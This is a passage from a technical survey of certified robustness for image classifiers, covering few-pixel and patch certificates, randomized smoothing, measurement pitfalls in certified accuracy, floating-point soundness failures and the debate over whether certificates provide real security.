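| 65 | 98.05% | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 98.75% | 4 | 5 |

With ten pixels per copy, a unanimous vote would guarantee robustness to 52 changed pixels, but the network misclassifies so many copies that votes are seldom close to unanimous. With 100 pixels per copy, votes are nearly unanimous, and the formula limits the guarantee. The highest median guarantee, 8 pixels, occurs at m = 40 and m = 45, with higher clean accuracy at m = 45.

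The input must also distinguish missing pixels from real ones. Levine and Feizi encode each pixel as two numbers, its value $s$ and $1 - s$. Black is (0, 1), white is (1, 0), and a missing pixel is (0, 0), which no shade of grey can produce. Filling the gaps with the average grey of the training images works almost as well, with a median certificate of 7, because few real pixels have that shade. A method that Lee and colleagues published at about the same time fills them with random values, which the network cannot distinguish from real pixels, and the median certificate is only 4.

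Voting also works with networks that few-pixel verifiers cannot handle, because it only requires running the network. On ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes, the best median certificate was 16 pixels. Clean accuracy was 61.00%, compared with 76.15% for the same kind of network without voting.

### What sampling adds to the guarantee

There are more than $10^{73}$ ways to keep 45 of 784 pixels, too many to count the full vote. The program instead draws 1,000 copies to find the leading class, then 10,000 new ones to compute a 95% confidence lower bound on that class's share of the full vote. It uses this bound in place of $p$.

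If 8,900 of the 10,000 copies get the label 3, the lower limit is about 88.5%, which is above the 87.8% required for eight pixels. If 8,800 do, the limit is slightly below 87.5%, so the digit gets no certificate for eight pixels, even though the observed share of 88.0% is above the requirement.

At 95% confidence, the chance that random sampling produces an incorrect certificate for any one digit is at most 5%. Levine and Feizi repeated the MNIST test with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, and the median certificate was still 8 pixels.

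The classifier may also *abstain*, giving no answer because the leading classes are too close to separate with the copies it has drawn. At m = 45 it abstained on 0.45% of the unaltered digits. Papers on such methods usually count abstentions as failures. For example, *SPLITZ* (2024) reports "approximate certified test accuracy", which includes an image only if the classifier labels it correctly, certifies it at the required size and does not abstain.

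A classifier may abstain on an altered image even when the prediction is certified. The certificate guarantees that the correct class would still win a vote over all possible copies, but its share of the vote may be as low as 50.1%. A sample of 10,000 copies may be too small to distinguish such a narrow majority from a tie.

The guarantee applies to the voting classifier as a whole. The network inside it may mislabel one in ten copies of a certified digit, and the certificate does not limit what an attacker could do to that network if it were run once on a complete image. Every answer therefore requires thousands of runs, even when nobody wants a certificate.

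Levine and Feizi also tested their classifier with the pointwise attack of Schott and colleagues. They report that the attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, compared with 4 for Madry's network and 22 for the version of ABS with rounding. Schott and colleagues report 36 for that version of ABS, so Levine and Feizi's claim to have beaten it is doubtful.

The median of 31 changes comes from only 275 digits, because each step of the attack required 10,000 runs of the network. The test counted an abstention as a success for the attacker. But Sparse-RS later showed that the pointwise attack had greatly overestimated the robustness of ABS, so a stronger attack might need far fewer than 31 changes here too. The median digit's true robustness lies between the certificate of 8 and the 31 changes this attack needed.

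### Voting over fixed groups of pixels

Sampling is unnecessary if the views are few and fixed. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, divide the pixels into T non-overlapping groups and train a separate small network on each. Each changed pixel can then alter at most one vote, and the program can count all T votes exactly.

Suppose there are 60 groups, and 40 networks vote for the digit 3, 12 vote for the digit 8 and the remaining eight vote for other digits. Changing a vote from 3 to 8 reduces the lead of 28 by two. After 14 such changes both classes have 26 votes, and the tie goes to the smaller digit, which is 3. The certificate therefore covers up to 14 changed pixels. In general, the certified number of pixels is half the lead, rounded down. If a tie would go to the rival, one is subtracted from the lead before halving.

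The eight networks that voted for neither class add nothing to this certificate. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also use a run-off, in which every network votes for whichever of the top two classes it scores higher. An attacker must either push the correct class out of the top two or make it lose the run-off, and the certificate is the number of changes required by whichever route needs fewer. On MNIST, the run-off raised the median certificate from 9 pixels to 12.

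Altered pixels can affect a smaller share of the votes when the copies are random than when the pixels are split into disjoint groups of the same size, because one random copy may contain several altered pixels and still count as only one vote. Eight altered pixels can affect 37.8% of random 45-pixel copies, compared with about 46% of disjoint 45-pixel groups.

Using separate networks more than makes up for this. The median certificate of 12 was achieved with 60 groups, so each network received only about 13 pixels. Levine and Feizi's single network had a median certificate of 0 with either 10 or 15 pixels, probably because it has to classify images from any selection of pixels, whereas each of the 60 networks always receives the same ones. Spacing each group's pixels evenly across the digit gave certified accuracies up to 11.9 points higher than choosing the groups at random.

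Hammoudeh and Lowd compare their method, which uses disjoint groups of pixels, with random ablation. Under Jia and colleagues' certificate, random ablation has a median certified robustness of 10 pixels and a clean accuracy of 93.1%. At the same median, disjoint groups have a clean accuracy of 96.1%, but this falls to 87.2% at their best median of 12 pixels. Certifying a digit takes 2.9 milliseconds with disjoint groups and 0.68 seconds with ablation. Training the 60 networks for disjoint groups takes about ten times as long as training the one network for ablation.

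The guarantee also covers an attacker who tampers with the training images. Someone who controls one pixel position in every training image and in the test image affects only one of the 60 networks. Random ablation doesn't protect against this attack, because all its votes come from one network trained on every pixel.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional $\ell_p$ Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes a version that uses fixed views but only one network, with each pixel appearing in exactly one view. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its certificates were somewhat smaller than those of random ablation, but they are exact and much faster to compute. Certifying an ImageNet photograph took 0.13 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 16 seconds on four for random ablation.

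### Distance to boxes

A classifier can limit each pixel's influence without voting. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) introduces Box-NN, which represents each class by a collection of boxes and chooses the class of the nearest box. A box gives a permitted range for every pixel, and the distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges.

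Changing one pixel changes the distance to any box by at most one, so the reasoning behind the L2 bound for ABS also works for counts of pixels. If $d_1$ is the distance to the nearest box and $d_2$ the distance to the nearest box of any other class, k changes cannot alter the answer as long as

$$k < \frac{d_2 - d_1}{2}.$$

If the nearest box for 3 is 20 pixels away and the nearest rival box is 47 away, the certificate covers changes to 13 pixels, because after 13 changes the box for 3 is at most 33 pixels away and every rival box is at least 34 away.

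Good boxes are hard to learn by gradient descent because the gradient of a pixel count is zero almost everywhere. Pal and colleagues start with boxes that extend 0.1 on either side of randomly chosen training images. During training, they replace the count with the total amount by which pixels lie outside their ranges, and replace the nearest box with a weighted average over all the boxes. The finished classifier uses the true counts, so these substitutions do not weaken the proof.

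The published median certificates are:

| Method | Guarantee | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ablation, Levine and Feizi's certificate | 95% confidence | 8 | 16 |
| Random ablation, Jia and colleagues' certificate | 95% confidence | 10 | – |
| Disjoint groups, simple vote | Exact | 9 | – |
| Disjoint groups, run-off | Exact | 12 | – |
| Box-NN | Exact | 13 | 22 |

Box-NN's lead on MNIST may be an artefact of rounding. The theorem requires k to be strictly less than half the difference in distances, but the paper's formula for certified accuracy also counts images where k equals half the difference. A digit with a difference of 26 would count as certified for 13 pixels, although the proof covers only 12. If the median digit is one of these images, Box-NN ties with the run-off.

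Box-NN also does worse than the voting classifiers when k is small, because the voting classifiers' higher clean accuracy matters more there. Pal and colleagues say that boxes are harder to learn on more complicated images. The certificates are probably larger on Fashion-MNIST because garments fill more of the frame than pen strokes do, so an attacker has more pixels to overcome.

Their theoretical argument for boxes is that classes must occupy small regions of the space of images if any classifier is to resist few-pixel attacks. They prove that if a classifier resists k changes on most images, then most images of at least one class lie in a set whose volume is at most

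$$C\,e^{-k^2/784},$$

where $C$ is at least 1. At k = 13 the exponential factor is about 0.81, so the theorem permits a set that fills four fifths of the whole space. It becomes informative only when k is well above 28, the square root of 784, and no method in the table has a median certificate that large.

### When the altered pixels form a patch

A 5 by 5 patch changes 25 adjacent pixels. A few-pixel certificate for k = 25 would cover it, but 25 is almost twice the best median certificate on MNIST. Random ablation gives no stronger guarantee when the pixels are adjacent, because every set of 25 pixels has the same chance of having at least one pixel in a random copy. At m = 45, this happens in about 78% of copies, which is far too many for a certificate.

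Views made of adjacent pixels work better against patches. Suppose a network sees one vertical strip of the digit at a time, each two pixels wide, with a strip starting at each of the 28 columns and the last wrapping round to the first. A 5×5 patch touches only 6 of the 28 strips, so a lead of 13 votes is enough for a certificate. An attacker who could scatter 25 changes would need only 14 of them to touch every strip. Knowing the patch's shape also reduces the number of possible attacks, from about $10^{47}$ choices of 25 pixels to 576 patch positions.

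Bound propagation is also practical with so few positions. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) treat each position as an attack that can set a fixed subset of pixels to any valid values. They compute interval bounds for each position and take the lowest margin over all of them. Computing bounds for every position during training would take too long, so they train on a few positions at a time, chosen at random or by a second network that predicts where a patch would do the most damage. To certify a finished network, they check every position.

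They turned to proofs after breaking two earlier defences that tried to detect and suppress patches. One of these had 78% accuracy on ImageNet against an attack that ignored the defence, but only 14% against an attack that took it into account.

For 5 by 5 patches on MNIST, bound-based training certified 60.4% of the test images with a clean accuracy of 92.0%, while voting over parts of the image certified 52.44% with a clean accuracy of 96.54%. On CIFAR-10, voting certified a larger share of the images than bound-based training. Hammoudeh and Lowd's 2024 conference paper includes Levine and Feizi's 2020 strip voting and Metzen and Yatsura's 2021 patch defence, BagCert, in its comparison. It also tests every rectangle of exactly 24 pixels, from a single row to a single column.

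| Method (CIFAR-10) | 5 by 5 patch | 24-pixel rectangles, worst shape | 24-pixel rectangles, best shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound-based training | 30.30% | – | – |
| Strip voting | 57.69% | 0.0% | 72.68% |
| BagCert | 59.95% | 43.11% | 60.17% |
| Disjoint groups, run-off | 40.95% | 41.60% | 41.60% |
| Random ablation, Jia and colleagues' certificate | 36.43% | 37.31% | 37.31% |

Strip voting works best against a tall, thin column, which touches few vertical strips. It certifies nothing against a single row of 24 pixels, because the row crosses most of the strips in an image 32 pixels wide. Disjoint groups certify fewer images against square patches, but almost as many as BagCert against the worst-case rectangle. Their guarantee also covers several patches at once, or 24 scattered pixels.

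### Gaussian noise and whole-image attacks

Voting over partial views gives no guarantee against the whole-image attack, because if every pixel has changed, however slightly, every copy contains an altered pixel and Δ is 1. *Randomized smoothing* instead keeps all the pixels, adds Gaussian noise to each one, and takes the most common label over many noisy copies. A small change to the image then makes little difference to the distribution of noisy copies that the network receives.

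Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that this protects well against L2 changes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the correct class has a vote share $p$ above one half, no change with an L2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. The worst possible network has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. In that direction the noise is a simple bell curve, so a share $p$ on the correct side means that the boundary is exactly $R$ away. Moving the image by $R$ makes the vote even.

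With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 99%, $R$ is about 1.16. But a change of ε to each of 784 pixels has an L2 length of

$$\sqrt{784\,\varepsilon^2} = 28\,\varepsilon,$$

so the certificate covers a whole-image attack only up to ε = 1.16/28, or about 0.04. Reaching ε = 0.3 with the same vote share would require σ = 3.6, and noise more than three times as large as the whole range from black to white would bury the digit. Certified training with interval bounds reaches 93.80% certified accuracy at that ε.

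The loss grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so the same $R$ covers about 5 grey levels per value, which is enough for the common test at 2/255 but not for 8/255. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so $R$ covers less than one grey level per value.

For Gaussian noise and a known vote share, $R/28$ is the best L-infinity guarantee that holds for every network on digit-sized images, so a better conversion from L2 to L-infinity would not improve it. A particular network may be more robust, but the worst-case network may have a flat boundary that gives every pixel equal weight, and changing every pixel by $R/28$ is then enough to reach the boundary.

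Gaussian smoothing is also a poor defence against few-pixel attacks. Changing $k$ pixels from black to white is a perturbation of L2 length $\sqrt{k}$, so a certified radius $R$ of 1.16 covers only one such change. Jia and colleagues compared Gaussian smoothing with random ablation on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the top three. With five pixels changed, certificates converted from Gaussian smoothing covered 9.0% of the images, and those from random ablation covered 69.2%.

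## How certified accuracy is measured and what it tells a reader

A network's certified accuracy depends on the verifier, the test images and the computer as well as on the network itself. An example is the row of Deng and colleagues' FocusBranch results for bfc1, the PGD-trained fully connected MNIST network that they later retrained, against an attacker who may change any five pixels over the full range (k = 5).

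| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any attack | 1 |
| Classified correctly, but a successful attack is known | 31 |
| Classified correctly, undecided | 21 |
| Classified correctly and certified | 47 |
| Total | 100 |

Certified accuracy over all 100 images is 47%. No attack is known for 68 of the images, so the true robust accuracy on this set is at most 68%. The 21 undecided images, which Deng and colleagues list as timeouts, account for the difference.

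Deng and colleagues also give a rate of 69.1%, which is the 47 certified images divided by the 68 with no known attack. This rate is useful for comparing verifiers because it leaves out images that no verifier could certify. It is a poor measure of the network because a better attack would raise it. If a new attack broke 11 of the undecided images, the rate would rise to 47 out of 57, or 82.5%, even though no more images were certified. Over the 11 networks they tested at k = 5, FocusBranch certified 86.6% of the images with no known attack, but only 58.3% of all 1,100 images.

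Dividing the number of certified images by the number classified correctly gives a third figure. For bfc1 it is close to certified accuracy, because the network misclassified only one digit. The figures differ more for the larger of the two Fashion-MNIST networks at k = 5, where the 32 certified images are 32% of all the images, 37.2% of the 86 classified correctly, and 59.3% of the 54 with no known attack.

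### Sampling error

The 47% is exact for these 100 digits. As an estimate for all digits from the same source, it has a sampling error. If the images were a random sample, the usual 95% interval for a share $p$ of $n$ images would be

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is 47% ± 9.8 points, or about 37% to 57%. The same formula puts the upper limit of 68% between about 59% and 77%. A longer time limit could narrow the gap between 47% and 68%, but only more images would narrow these intervals. With 10,000 images, the first would shrink to about one point on either side.

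Even 10,000 images are too few to separate some methods. AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 93.98% at ε = 0.3 has a sampling error of about 0.47 points, which is more than its lead over any other method that Mao and colleagues retrained. Testing two networks on the same images allows a more precise comparison, because only the images on which their results differ affect it. A reader cannot work out how many such images there are from the two percentages alone.

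The formula does not apply to images chosen in another way. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, for example, used the first 100 test images for each network. LeCun and colleagues describe the first 5,000 MNIST test images as cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so results on images from the start of the test set may be too favourable.

### What changes the figure without changing the network

On the same 68 digits and with the same time limit, CoVerD with the k-largest bound certified nine images, which would make bfc1's certified accuracy 9% instead of 47%. FocusBranch itself certified four when Deng and colleagues ran it on one graphics processor, without parallel processing and with fewer samples for planning. The network was equally robust in all three tests, so the differences come from the verifier and how it was run.

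FocusBranch stops work on an image immediately if it predicts a running time of more than twice the 30-minute limit, and Deng and colleagues count such images as timeouts. Some of these images may therefore have run for much less than 30 minutes. Timing noise can also change which images the program certifies. A later version smooths the running times it measures for planning and produced the same plan each time in repeated tests, but the published results come from the earlier version.

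The pixel scale can also cause errors. Many programs for MNIST subtract about 0.13 from each pixel and divide by about 0.31 before the network receives the image. If someone then runs a verifier at ε = 0.3 on the network's own scale, a proof covers only changes of up to 0.3 × 0.31, or about 0.09, on the original scale from 0 to 1. Full-range attacks are affected too. If a program limits the rescaled values to between 0 and 1, as auto_LiRPA does, it considers only greys between 0.13 and 0.44 on the original scale.

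A voting classifier's certified accuracy also depends on how abstentions are counted. If a classifier gives correct, certified answers for 800 of 1,000 digits and abstains on 100, its certified accuracy is 80% when abstentions count as failures and 88.9% when they are left out of the total. Under the second method, a classifier could raise its certified accuracy further by abstaining on more of the difficult digits.

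### Curves, medians and averages

A single percentage applies to one size of attack. A curve of certified accuracy against ε or k shows how quickly certified accuracy falls as the attack grows. For bfc1, it falls from 91% at k = 3 to 81% at k = 4, 47% at k = 5 and 13% at k = 6. The curve cannot rise, because a certificate for one size also covers every smaller size.

The median certificate for bfc1 is four pixels, because certified accuracy is above 50% at k = 4 but not at k = 5. The true median robustness may be six pixels or more, because known six-pixel attacks leave 59% of the images correctly classified.

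All the points on a certified-accuracy curve should come from the same classifier. Certified-training results at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 usually come from separate networks, each trained for one perturbation size. A line joining those results would describe the training method, and there may be no single network that achieves both.

The *average certified radius* is the average size of the certificates over the test set, with zero for misclassified images. It equals the area under the curve,

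$$\text{average radius} = \int_0^\infty \text{certified accuracy}(r)\, dr.$$

For pixel counts, the integral becomes a sum over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The average for bfc1 is at least 3 × 0.91 + 0.81 + 0.47 + 0.13 = 4.14 pixels, because the sum includes only certificates up to k = 6.

A useless classifier can have a very high average certificate. One that answers "1" for every MNIST image is right on about a tenth of them, and no attack can change its answer, so those images have certificates for all 784 pixels. Its average certificate is about 78 pixels, while its median is zero. The best median certificates on MNIST are 12 or 13 pixels, from classifiers that recognise most digits.

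*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for Gaussian smoothing with L2 certificates. For any classification problem, a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an average certified radius as large as desired, if the certifying program draws enough noisy copies of each image.

They illustrate this with two classifiers for a problem with two equally common classes. One always gives the same answer, so it is right on half the images and its noisy copies always agree. The other is right on every image, with 90% of the noisy copies voting for the correct class. With σ = 1, the average radii are:

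| Noisy copies per image | Always the same answer | Right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The two classifiers swap order twice, although neither is modified. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher average. Its votes are unanimous, so its confidence limit approaches 100% as the number of copies increases, and its radius grows without limit.

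Improving on easy images also raises the average much more than improving on hard ones. With 100,000 copies and σ = 1, raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. On a hard image, the same gain requires raising the share from zero to 76%.

To test whether this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues designed a training method around it. The method drops hard images, samples easy ones more often and searches for noise that causes mistakes on them. On CIFAR-10 it achieved a higher average than every earlier method they compared. These are their certified accuracies at σ = 1 for four L2 radii. CAT-RS was the best earlier method, and Gaussian training only adds noise to the training images.

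| Training | Average radius | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

The new method has the highest average, but its accuracy at radius 0 is 9.5 percentage points lower than that of Gaussian training. The median ranks the two methods in the opposite order, since only Gaussian training has a median above zero. The average and median don't show that the two methods' curves cross, which means neither method is better at every radius.

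Sun and colleagues found ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that trained or designed their own networks and claimed a record. Seven based the claim on the average certified radius alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius, using the best noise level for that radius. If the number of noisy copies may vary, they also recommend reporting how the vote shares are distributed over the test images.

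Their first recommendation suits comparisons of training methods. Someone choosing a classifier also needs its individual curve. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, Gaussian training at σ = 0.25 has the highest accuracy at radius 0, 81.3%, but certifies nothing at radius 1.

### A certificate for one incoming image

Certified accuracy describes images that people have already labelled, whereas a classifier in use receives unlabelled ones. If bfc1 received unaltered digits from the same source and FocusBranch checked each one under the same conditions, about 47% would be correctly classified and certified, give or take the sampling error. That percentage is not the probability that a particular answer is right. A certified answer will stay the same under any five pixel changes, but it may be wrong even for the unaltered image.

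Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a smoothed classifier that chooses the same class for every image, with a vote share of 75%. Every image gets a certificate, but the certificates don't help a reader judge whether an answer is correct.

Researchers can find out how often certified answers are wrong by running the verifier on misclassified test images too. Suppose it certifies 900 of 1,000 test images and the network misclassifies nine of those 900. Certified accuracy is then 89.1%, and 1% of the certified answers are wrong. The second figure is more useful to someone who receives a certified answer, provided that the incoming images resemble the test images and nobody has altered them.

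### When the incoming image may already be altered

An attacker may have changed the image before the classifier and the verifier receive it. Suppose that an original image of a 3 is 0.15 in L-infinity distance from the nearest image that the network labels 8. For simplicity, suppose also that the boundary between 3 and 8 is always the nearest decision boundary. The attacker moves the image straight toward the images labeled 8, and the verifier checks the changed image at ε = 0.1.

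| Attacker's change | Answer | Distance to the boundary | Certificate at 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.3 | 8 | 0.15 | Yes |

In the last row, a successfully altered image has a valid certificate for the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues state as a general theorem that a certificate alone does not show whether someone has attacked the image.

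A certificate is more informative if the attacker cannot exceed the stated limit. If that limit is 0.1, the original image is within 0.1 of the incoming one, so the incoming image's certificate also covers the original, and the classifier would have given it the same answer. The attacker therefore did not cause the answer, although it may be wrong for both images. The same reasoning works for few-pixel and patch attacks, because undoing a change involves the same pixels. It can fail for the local limits of Croce and Hein, which they compute from the original image, because the altered image may have different limits and a certificate based on those may not cover the original.

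In the second row of the table, the attacker stayed within 0.1 and the answer is still right, but the altered image has no certificate. To ensure that every altered image remains certifiable at ε, the original must be robust at 2ε, because an image within ε of the altered one may be up to 2ε from the original. For few-pixel attacks, the requirement is 2k. FocusBranch certified 91% of the digits for bfc1 at k = 3 but only 13% at k = 6. It has therefore proved for 13% of the digits that, after an attacker changes three pixels, the altered image can still be certified against changes to any three pixels.

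A classifier can also be designed to abstain near its boundaries. Cullen and colleagues describe *global robustness*, which requires that no two images within ε of each other get different answers, unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. An L-infinity-distance network can meet this requirement by abstaining whenever its margin is ε or less. Suppose it labelled one image 3 and another image within ε of it 8. The score for 3 minus the score for 8 would have to be above ε on the first and below −ε on the second, a change of more than 2ε, which is impossible within a distance of ε. This property covers all images, including those outside the test set, but it does not guarantee correct answers.

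### When a permitted change turns one digit into another

A certificate is useful only if a person would give every permitted image the same label. The mid-grey image shows that this condition must fail by ε = 0.5, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* measures how often it fails at smaller values of ε.

The researchers wrote a program that takes an MNIST test digit and finds a similar training digit from another class. The program may rotate or shift the training digit slightly to improve the match. It then makes the test digit more like the match, within the permitted change. When only a few pixels may change, it groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies only some of the clusters. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the L-infinity limit.

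Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled it chose the same new digit.

| Permitted change | How the image was made | Share relabelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | By hand | 88% |
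| Few pixels, full range (L0) | Program | 55% |

The researchers tested a network with 87% certified accuracy at ε = 0.4 on these images. Of the 100 images that the program had altered at that size, the network kept the original label on 96, but its label matched the one people gave on only 63 (60 according to the paper's introduction). On the images altered by hand, its label matched theirs 12% of the time. The proofs were correct, but for many of these images they guaranteed a label that people considered wrong.

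These results also limit the certified accuracy of any classifier that always agrees with people, because it cannot be certified on an image if people see a different digit somewhere within ε of it. At ε = 0.3, such a classifier could be certified on at most 74% of the digits altered by hand. With only 50 digits, the sampling error is about 12 points, but the certified accuracies of about 94% reported at this ε are still too high for networks that agree with people throughout the permitted sets. At ε = 0.4, the limit is 12%, well below the network's certified accuracy of 87%.

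Networks can be so stable partly because MNIST contains shortcuts. The researchers point out that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and that changes of 0.4 do not destroy this clue. A network can use it to get high certified accuracy, although brightness has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

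The few-pixel results do not involve certified networks. On the alterations that changed people's labels, an undefended network agreed with the new labels 80% of the time, compared with 58% for ABS, 47% for ABS with rounding and 38% for another classifier designed to resist few-pixel attacks. The few-pixel robustness of these last three classifiers had been tested only with attacks. The experiment therefore shows that resisting such attacks can make a classifier ignore meaningful changes, but it does not show that existing few-pixel certificates have this effect.

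The successful alterations changed a median of 25 pixels. That is about twice the best median certificate and many more than the three to six pixels in the FocusBranch tests, so relabelling is probably less of a problem for published few-pixel certificates than for L-infinity certificates at ε = 0.3. It could still affect some digits, because the program does not always find the smallest change that would alter a person's answer.

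### Rounding errors in the running network

Most proofs assume that a network is evaluated in exact arithmetic. Computers usually run it in *floating-point* arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In single precision, for example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 instead of 1. An image whose margin is barely positive in exact arithmetic may therefore have a margin of zero or less when a computer runs the network.

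Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this with a certifier for L2 changes that uses exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. For naturally trained networks, Murray found images that contradict the certificates, but only when the permitted changes were extremely small. At the standard sizes, a search around the certified test images found none.

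The result was different for a network whose weights Murray had altered to magnify rounding errors. On MNIST, its clean accuracy was almost unchanged and the certifier approved 9,549 test images. For 24 of these, the search found a permitted image that the running network classified differently. The search could have missed others.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that the order of operations matters too. Changing the order of a long sum can change the rounded result, and parallel hardware may use a different order each time. They built networks that behave differently in a particular computing environment than in theory, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because the classifier still rounds.

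In Murray's tests, verification failed at standard perturbation sizes only when the network's weights had been deliberately altered, and Szász and colleagues also built their networks to mislead. These findings therefore matter most when the network comes from someone who might want to deceive the verifier, and are weaker evidence against the published accuracies of networks that researchers trained themselves.

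To account for rounding, Murray calculates how far it could move the network's outputs on any permitted image and requires a larger margin. An L-infinity-distance network, for example, needs a margin above 2ε in exact arithmetic. If rounding can shift the computed margin by at most δ on any permitted image, a computed margin above 2ε + 2δ is enough, because it allows for an error of δ on both the original and the altered image. In Murray's tests, the stricter requirement removed few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra high-precision measurements restored most of them.

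Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should analyze the network as it will actually run, including its numerical precision and every possible order of operations. They expect this to be much harder to compute. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because its rounding error can be bounded.

### The dispute over security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. They worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other precautions, even though an attacker can make changes the certificate does not cover, such as rotating the image. They also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where a search would be useless, and recommend giving only trusted users access to them.

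They also object to how researchers present results. A certified distance means little without information about the images, because a distance of 2 might include every other image in one collection and none in another. They ask for comparisons of memory use, running time and suitability for parallel computing, and for tests beyond the usual image collections. They consider the VNN-COMP contests a good model for such comparisons, but note that the contests do not include randomized smoothing.

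Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that a certificate can improve security without making a system completely secure, but they argue that the improvement may be lost if the certificate makes users complacent. They also respond to the objection that the methods are still meant for technical users, who can be expected to know the limits, by pointing out that other people in an organisation may rely on the results without understanding them.

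Another reply is that certificates were never meant to cover every attack. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) defines certified robustness as a proof that a model's outputs are reliable under a certain threat model. By that definition, a successful attack that changes six pixels does not contradict a certificate for five. Cullen and colleagues similarly conclude by asking researchers to present certificates as limited assurances tied to particular threats, sizes of change and data. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether users understand those limits.

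A certificate's value for security also depends on whether anything holds the attacker to the stated limit. The size of a sticker can restrict a physical patch attack. But someone who submits an image file can usually change all 784 pixels by any amount, and no one can determine from the altered file alone whether the attacker stayed within five pixels or ε = 0.3.
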